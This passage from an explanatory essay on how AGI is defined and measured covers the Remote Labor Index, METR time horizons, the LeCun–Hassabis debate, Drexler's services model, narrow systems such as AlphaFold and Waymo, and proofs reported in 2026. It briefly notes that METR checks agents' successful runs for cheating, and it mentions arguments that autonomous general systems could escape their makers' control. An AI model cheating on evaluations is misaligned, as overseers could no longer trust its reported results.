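For several years, a great deal of money depended on this vague definition. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off by declaring that it had built AGI, even though the definition included no test for this.

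In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of earning its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but it is a poor guide to generality. A hugely popular narrow product might earn $100 billion, and a general system might not if competitors sold something just as good.

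In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel confirmed AGI. The companies later replaced that condition with the fixed term that Huxiu reported, so Brockman's remark at the Astra launch did not start a legal fight with OpenAI's biggest investor.

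### Tests made from paid work

The closest thing to Nilsson's test for work at a computer is the Remote Labor Index. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. They ended up with 240 projects and kept 230 private so that developers could not train on them. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

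An AI agent receives the same client brief and files that the freelancer had. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority decides that the client would accept the agent's work.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing pieces in 36%. Some agents returned eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. They did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to gaps in the mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues had listed, especially an inability to look at or listen to the finished work and fix its mistakes.

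Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%. That is remarkable progress on whole projects that people had paid for, but it is still less than half, so even on this set of jobs Fable 5.2 falls short of "most".

It is harder to say how far short AI falls. Nobody has published how a second freelancer would score against the first, and that score could be well below 100%. A $50 logo also counts as much toward the percentage as a $10,000 building design. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only $1,720 of the set's total value of $143,991, or 1.2%.

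Mazeika and colleagues also measure what they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the price of the whole set of projects if a client always picks the cheaper acceptable option. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. An AI does the first acceptably for $10, does the second for $250, and fails at the third. Its automation rate is 67%, but the client pays $910 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is only 9%.

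The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work done in teams. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI scoring 100% might still be worse than people at these kinds of work.

AI scores much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economic value. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy and are written by professionals in those occupations. Other professionals compare the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives GPT-5.5, a model from the spring of 2026, a score of 84.9%. Astra, a later model, scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, even though GPT-5.5's GDPval score, taken alone, would suggest that AI had already passed the charter's "most". Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval tests kinds of tasks common to many professions, such as writing and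 web research, whereas their own test requires a finished project. An AI can do many of a worker's tasks well without being able to do the worker's job.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noticed that OpenAI's launch materials left GDPval out, which was odd for a company announcing the AGI era. What OpenAI did publish included these three benchmarks of computer use and office work:

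| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Astra scored 72.6% on a version of OSWorld that works without internet access. The test gives credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of them. Partial credit helps researchers track progress, but an office has little use for an expense claim with only three of its four receipts. AutomationBench shows a much larger improvement from one model to the next, starting from a much lower score. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, another professional test, so its results on "professional work" depend heavily on which work is tested.

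The research group Epoch AI tested models directly by giving them some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them were at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures work differently. It asks how long a task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this the AI's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

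1. Hire professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. (METR uses the geometric mean, which a few very slow attempts affect less. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.)
2. Run the AI agent on each task six times, and check successful runs for cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
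4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers imply a k of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require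 many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut GPT-5's horizon to about a fifth. It cut Astra's to about a tenth, from about 12 hours to about 70 minutes, according to Huxiu's figures. The shorter horizon is more relevant to anyone replacing a worker, and many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. The longer one may be fine when someone can easily check the result and try again.

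By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's (2026) earlier estimate of about seven months for the longer period since GPT-2. If the best model's horizon shrinks by the same proportion as GPT-5's or Astra's did when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its 80% horizon is between two and a half and five hours.

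A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all 27-hour jobs, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a 27-hour task is one that might take a newly hired specialist 27 hours and someone who knew the project much less. Even within these fields, success is uneven. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

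Two reanalyses suggest that METR's trend is solid, but that the horizons themselves are less certain and equal steps on its chart have not always been equally difficult. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human timings were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are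 tenfold increases.

It is much less clear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy in mathematics and programming but difficult where success is hard to judge quickly. Models still lag on tasks that are hard to score, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they are improving.

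The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap between test conditions and ordinary work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds the projection 133 times too high for OpenAI and 177 times too high for Google, which would put their real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's index, and METR never measured it. Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for Astra would be about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a big difference for a company with strong reasons to use its own models well.

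### Judging AI by its effects

All of these tests measure ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. Critics can object that this definition has little to do with generality.

An AI system that only designs materials could transform society as thoroughly as the steam engine did if it found one that made energy almost free, even if it could do no other work. Conversely, a system that could do every human job would transform very little if a government kept it locked in a single laboratory. Karnofsky would accept both examples, since he wasn't trying to define AGI. They are a problem only for people who use "AGI" and "transformative AI" interchangeably.

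The employment test is stronger here. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people learned other jobs, but the calculators could not. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general abilities to learn future remote jobs too. They add that this holds only if developers have not fitted the AI too closely to the jobs in the test. A good way to check would be to give the AI a kind of job that did not exist when its developers trained it.

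A more serious objection to defining AI by its effects is that people may recognise those effects only long after they begin. The expression "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the change began. If a government may act only once AI has had effects on that scale, it will act far too late. The effects also depend on things other than the AI, such as laws, factories and how quickly firms reorganise, and Amodei himself expects these to slow down even a very capable system.

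Defenders of the definition reply that policy has to deal with AI's effects. A labour ministry needs to know how many people will lose their jobs and when. A translator replaced by an AI system is out of work whether or not that system can also play chess. It would be a serious mistake, they argue, for a government to refuse to prepare for mass unemployment until researchers agreed that the AI causing it was general.

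This reply seems right about what governments should prepare for, but it leaves open when they should start. To decide that, they need forecasts based on signs that appear before the effects do, such as the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons. Ability is therefore still needed as evidence, even if it plays no part in the definition.

But the effect-based view has one clear advantage over the employment test. Almost no one is paid to design plagues, so an AI that could design one would add almost nothing to a tally of economically valuable work. Under Karnofsky's definition, it would qualify once the consequences were large enough, though in this case that would be too late for the definition to be useful.

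## The view that specialised systems could do as much

Under Karnofsky's definition, AI can transform society without being general. Several researchers go further and argue that a single general system is the wrong thing to look for or build. Some doubt that even people have general intelligence. Others think broad abilities are valuable but expect them to come from many specialised systems working together.

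### Whether people are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised.

LeCun's main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Playing it well means searching an enormous tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory for that, "so we suck at it". In his view, we seem general to ourselves only because we never notice the problems beyond our reach. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we cannot imagine.

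Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he said a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

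LeCun and three colleagues replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention mean they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, probably the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. They also think evolution explains which tasks feel easy to us. Walking feels effortless because our ancestors' survival depended on it, but it is harder for machines than chess.

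Easwaran's doubt about universal computers also applies to Hassabis's point about Turing machines, since being able to run any program would not make an old laptop intelligent. Hassabis's point about the 747 is much better. Evolution cannot have selected our ancestors for designing aircraft, so people must have abilities that go well beyond the tasks they evolved to do.

LeCun is right that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but hardly anyone cares about most of the others, such as memorising a trillion random digits. Critics quoted by Fast Company say that a person is clearly a generalist compared with a calculator. Most definitions of AGI require only this comparative generality, so the disagreement is largely about what "general" means.

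Goldfeder and colleagues expect that objection and answer that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field. Researchers who take people as their model of generality may aim only to copy them, and so neglect useful tasks that no person can do. They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, or AI that can learn to beat people at any task they do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, though they refuse to call it general and don't want to measure progress against people.

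Many people would call a single system that met this definition AGI. The proposal's distinctive claim is an engineering prediction that the best system for any important task will be one that specialises in it.

### Why a specialist might win

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a developer with a fixed amount of energy has less to put into each task as the number of tasks grows. They see the same pressure in nature, where adapting to one environment often makes an organism worse suited to another, and in markets, where firms that don't do their particular job well enough go out of business. In machine learning, when two tasks compete for the same parts of a neural network, training on one can make the network worse at the other, which is called negative transfer. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry folding would match a specialist at either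 task.

The weakness of this argument is that learning one task doesn't always take resources away from another. A model that learns to read English for legal work doesn't have to learn it again for medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure, and much office work relies on the same language, arithmetic and common sense. Protein folding and laundry share very little, so using them as the example favours the argument.

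They also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by sending each question to a different part of its network, as some large models already do. One product could then contain thousands of specialists and still look like a single general system to its users, roughly as a defender of AGI would expect.

Someone can believe in general intelligence without thinking that LLMs are the way to build it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that he and LeCun separately doubted that LLMs would lead to human-level intelligence.

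### Whether AGI should be the goal

Other critics worry less about whether general intelligence exists than about what happens when a research field makes it the goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is bad science, since a vague claim is hard to refute. They also worry that money and luck will determine the field's goals, and that too few kinds of people will have a say.

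Their most interesting criticism is that definitions of AGI, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, present value judgments as technical decisions. They compare intelligence to health, a concept that already includes a view about what is good for people. The same criticism applies to definitions that look more practical. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing the same weight as mathematics. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, so it may leave out caring for one's own parents. Either choice might be reasonable, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

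Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the remaining trap generality debt, which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will eventually have to make. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that can help with anything. If nobody decides whether it should write discharge letters or suggest drug doses, nobody tests it properly for either. A company selling a system that only suggests doses would have had to consider what the system was for and how to test it before the first sale.

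Instead of AGI, they want researchers to pursue several specific goals at once and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI, though they offer it only as a fallback. They also say that disagreement over a concept can be healthy, as it has been with privacy and fairness, and they credit Morris and colleagues with explicitly calling for work on what people disagree about. Hidden values are therefore a better reason to state the values openly than to give up the goal.

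In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says of current models, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent." The article suggests that the cost of each task may matter far more. OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC Prize's first puzzles, but solving one cost about $30 in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in another.

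These are arguments about what researchers should aim for. They don't show that specialised systems could match a general one. To show that, someone would have to explain how a collection of narrow abilities becomes broad.

### How services could add up to general intelligence

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed account of this kind while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. His favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still end once it had translated the text.

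His mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI services for separate tasks, such as translating text or recognising images.
2. AI research is itself made up of tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training settings and writing tests. Developers automate these too, one at a time.
3. The automated research tasks become services that help to build other services. AI then improves faster and faster, although no single program has to rewrite itself.
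4. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, development services ask what is needed, propose a design, build it and test it. They then monitor the new service and upgrade it using feedback.
5. Coordinating services send each request to the right specialists and combine the results, so the client deals with what looks like a single system.

Drexler pictures all tasks as a floor, with similar tasks close together and each service as a tile. A request that falls on a tile gets an immediate answer, while one that falls in a gap goes to a slower layer beneath, where a development service trains a new specialised system. Below that is an even slower layer of systems that do AI research. To find the right tile, software could turn tasks and services into long lists of numbers and look for the closest match, as the shopping company Alibaba already did with billions of products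 and customers.

Once the services cover everything, including the creation of new services, the collection is as capable as any general agent. Drexler intends this to be true by definition and writes that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI". He thinks general intelligence is possible without a single agent that has its own aims, and that building such an agent would be harder and more dangerous without being more useful. Developers can test a bounded service before releasing it, and efficient training would discourage any activity unrelated to its task.

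He also separates learning from doing. A scientist who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve problems brilliantly. Similarly, a driverless car doesn't have to learn on the road if a central service learns from the whole fleet and sends out better software. This offers a way around the lack of long-term memory, for which GPT-5 lost ten points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. It suits driving, where a lesson from one car helps all the others, but is less suitable for keeping one client's accounts, because the details of that client's business are useless to everybody else and probably confidential.

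### Objections to the services model

Some work needs knowledge from several fields at once. Drexler says that organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, and that managing them together takes only a limited part of what each specialist knows. This is often true, but suppose a chemical plant's purchasing service finds a cheaper solvent. The chemistry service confirms that the reaction will still work, and the finance service approves the saving. Nobody consults the engineering service, which could have identified that the solvent dissolves the pump seals. The coordinator has to know enough about solvents and pumps to suspect a problem and ask.

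Drexler can point out that human companies face the same difficulty and manage it with reviews and checklists, but those companies also depend on people who know a little about everything. If the coordinator needs similarly broad knowledge, it starts to look like the general system that the model was meant to make unnecessary.

Unforeseen tasks are a related problem. Drexler's slower layers can build a specialist for a new task only if there is enough time and training data. In the first week of an epidemic caused by an unknown virus, a health ministry has little of either. It needs a system that can already reason from existing knowledge of other viruses.

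The objection that has gained most since 2019 is about cost. Drexler wrote when developers usually trained a separate model for each task. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report, and developers soon learned to train one large model on broad data and then adapt it cheaply to many uses. Suppose that a specialist and an adapted general model do a task equally well. The specialist is cheaper overall when

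n × (g − s) > B − a

- n is the number of times people will use the system.
- g is the cost of each use of the general model, and s is the cost of each use of the specialist.
- B is the cost of building the specialist, and a is the cost of adapting the general model.

If the specialist costs $5 million to build and one cent per use, while the general model costs $10,000 to adapt and $1 per use, the specialist becomes cheaper after about five million uses. A popular translation service would pass that number quickly, but a report that one company needs four times a year never would, and many tasks in the economy are like that report. In Drexler's model, automating development would lower B and make specialists worthwhile for rarer tasks. But if a general model does the developing, as when Astra wrote its own narrow programs for ARC Prize's maze, the cheap specialists depend on a general system.

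Customers may also prefer a system that takes over a whole job to a set of services they must direct, which would give companies a reason to combine the services into agents. Drexler expects some of this to happen. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that AGI will probably be built unless someone actively prevents it.

### What narrow systems have already changed

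The best evidence for specialised AI is what it has done outside the laboratory. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules, and the complicated shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Its public database now has more than 200 million predictions. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

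DeepMind said in 2025 that more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold. It also cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This difference is a better sign of AlphaFold's value than the number of users, though productive laboratories may also have been quicker to adopt it.

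AlphaFold depended on a great deal of human work. Biologists had spent decades determining the roughly 170,000 protein structures that DeepMind used to train it, and had agreed to share them in a public archive. DeepMind's researchers designed the network specifically to predict such structures. Scientists still have to decide which proteins are worth studying, check important predictions by experiment, and find out what a protein does in a living cell. A predicted shape can help someone design a drug, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe.

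Weather forecasting changed almost as quickly. Traditional forecasts divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate from the laws of physics what happens in each. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from about four decades of past weather. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. The centre began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physics model in February 2025.

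These models still rely on the older forecasting system. People maintain the satellites, balloons and weather stations, and physics-based software combines the readings into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which the models use as their starting point. The same kind of software produced the records that GraphCast trained on. After a model produces a forecast, human forecasters decide whether to issue a warning, and local officials decide whether to evacuate a town.

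Driving tests specialised AI differently, because almost anything can happen on a road. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

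California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued rides on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops, a car news site.

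People choose where Waymo's service runs, map the streets it uses, maintain and clean the cars, and advise them remotely when they get stuck. The safety figures therefore come from places that Waymo had prepared for, with people ready to help. Pedestrians in those places benefit no less from the safety, but the freeway incidents are the kind of trouble that critics of narrow AI expect, since a human driver who had never encountered that particular closure would usually understand why the police were blocking the road.

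AlphaFold, GraphCast and Waymo show that narrow AI can matter enormously, but also how much work it can take to build one specialised system. If every task needed a team like DeepMind's or Waymo's, people would automate the big tasks and still do millions of small ones themselves.

### Specialists and general models on the same tasks

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. DeepMind built AlphaProof to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

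A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five problems and scored 35 points. It read the questions and wrote its proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for a general reasoning model of its own. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was applying its models to famous open problems rather than contests.

Specialisation also contributed to the victory. Google had adapted a general model to a particular task, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict, by giving Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some tips for the Olympiad. Lean has also remained useful as a specialised checker, which mathematicians trust because it leaves so little room for judgment.

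In protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, general models have used specialised systems more than they have replaced them. Musser notes that today's LLMs can call on other computational modules for tasks they do poorly. An LLM helping a biologist can look up an AlphaFold prediction, explain it and suggest an experiment, without predicting the structure itself.

| Field | What specialists do best | What general models add |
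|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check each step of a formal proof | Find proofs, choose methods, explain results |
| Protein structure | Predict a shape from a sequence | Choose proteins to study, interpret predictions |
| Weather | Predict the next state of the atmosphere | Explain a forecast, adapt it to a user's needs |

The difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. Mathematicians write their knowledge down, a proof may draw on several branches of the subject, and a computer can check the result with little computation. This suits a model that learned from text and can practise on problems with known answers. Weather prediction means turning one huge grid of numbers into another. Learning from text about weather would help very little with that, and a network designed for the grid can do it quickly, using little computing power.

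If so, the specialised systems LeCun favours should do best on tasks that are stable, common and based on their own kind of data, while general models should do best on tasks that use widely shared knowledge or keep changing. Which tasks suit specialised systems can change, as mathematics shows, since it looked like a good fit for them in 2024.

### Building tools in place of AGI

Some people want society to choose specialised AI even if general AI would be more capable. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made this case in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as a combination of high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He thinks the danger comes from having all three together, so he would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two but not all three.

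AlphaFold would pass easily, since it is extremely capable at one task and takes no action by itself. A Waymo car would also pass because, although it acts alone, it only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject could be acceptable too if a person decided what happened next. To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run models, along with strict liability for the developers of the most dangerous systems. Tegmark argues that tools people can control would provide most of what they hope for from AGI, including better medicine and safer roads.

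Aguirre's claim is more cautious than LeCun's. He only has to show that specialised systems would be good enough for people to do without a general agent, not that they would outperform one. AlphaFold and Waymo support his claim. Mathematics supports it less, although a general model that proves theorems when asked could still count as a tool.

Critics doubt that the line could be maintained. Of the three properties, autonomy is the easiest to add later, because anyone with access to a capable general model can build a harness that lets it act on its own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it, so a cap that worked one year might be too loose the next.

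A country that gave up autonomous general systems might fall behind one that did not. Tegmark replies that a system its own makers can't control would be no use to any country, so each government has a selfish reason to forbid it at home. This argument is persuasive if governments believe that control would fail, but a government that expects to keep control will see an advantage in building such a system and have much less reason to accept the proposal.

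### A comparison that would settle it

The disagreement is about whether a collection of specialised systems can cover a wide range of real work, including work that nobody planned for, at a reasonable cost. Comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot at predicting protein shapes would do little to settle this, since nobody doubts that a specialist can win at its own task. Showing that a general model can attempt more tasks would not be enough either.

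A fair test of specialised against general AI would give two teams the same budget. One would build specialised systems and software to coordinate them, and the other would use a general model without any specialised AI. An independent group would give both teams several hundred real jobs, some common, some rare, and some that did not exist when the teams started. It would record the quality of the work, the time until the first acceptable result, and the full cost. That cost must include building any new specialised systems and every hour people spent preparing data, directing the systems or fixing mistakes. Otherwise, the human work around a system like AlphaFold would count as the machine's.

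The coordinator would be the biggest problem, because if the first team used an LLM to understand requests and choose specialists, its success would be partly due to a general model. One way to address this is to build a combined system and remove one part at a time. Suppose the full system completes 80 jobs out of 100, but only 65 without its specialists and 20 without its general model. On these invented numbers, the specialists would be useful, but the general model would account for most of the breadth. If removing the general model reduced the total by only five jobs, Drexler would have been right that broad ability doesn't need a general system at its centre.

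The results should also be broken down by how common each job is, because the cost formula predicts that specialists will do best on jobs people repeat millions of times and worst on rare ones. If cheap automated development, done without a general model, let specialists win on rare jobs too, the main objection to Drexler's model would fail. If specialists still lost on rare jobs, his services could do a large share of the world's work by volume, but people or general systems would have to do the rest.

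## How well current systems reason, predict and learn on the job

Neither a general model nor a team of specialists can have a stored procedure for work that nobody planned for, so either one has to reason its way to a method, predict what its actions will lead to, and learn from the results. By December 2026 there was very strong evidence that AI can reason, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer. The evidence was mixed on prediction and weaker still on learning from experience.

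### How models learn to reason at length

Reasoning lets a system solve a problem whose answer it has never seen. An accountant whose books are out by £270 can't look up the cause, but she may notice that 270 is divisible by nine. That often means someone swapped two digits, so she can look for a mistake such as 250 entered as 520.

An LLM produces text one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it has little room to work anything out. Writing down intermediate steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, in a report on its model R1. In outline:

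1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes many attempts, each with its reasoning.
2. A program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem.
4. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats over a huge number of problems.

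Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are right. The average mark is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. DeepSeek also divides these values by the spread of the marks. If all 16 attempts were wrong, each would count as zero and the model would learn nothing from them, so the problems should be hard, but the model must be able to solve them sometimes.

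DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, without giving it examples of good reasoning to copy. During training, its answers grew longer and it began rechecking earlier steps. Its success rate on AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. The study used fairly small open models, so the finding may not hold for the much longer training that companies have done since. Even if it does, a model that routinely solves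 a problem is far more useful than one that succeeds once in 200 tries.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that OpenAI had translated it into Lean, a proof-checking language, by the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

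The second result concerns how long it takes to find out whether a formula in n true-or-false variables is true for at least one combination of their values, a question stated in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods are faster, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must still grow in proportion to n in the worst case. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard.

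OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The discovery matters for theory but won't speed up any real program. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

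The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the number of primes below any given number stays about as close as possible to a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

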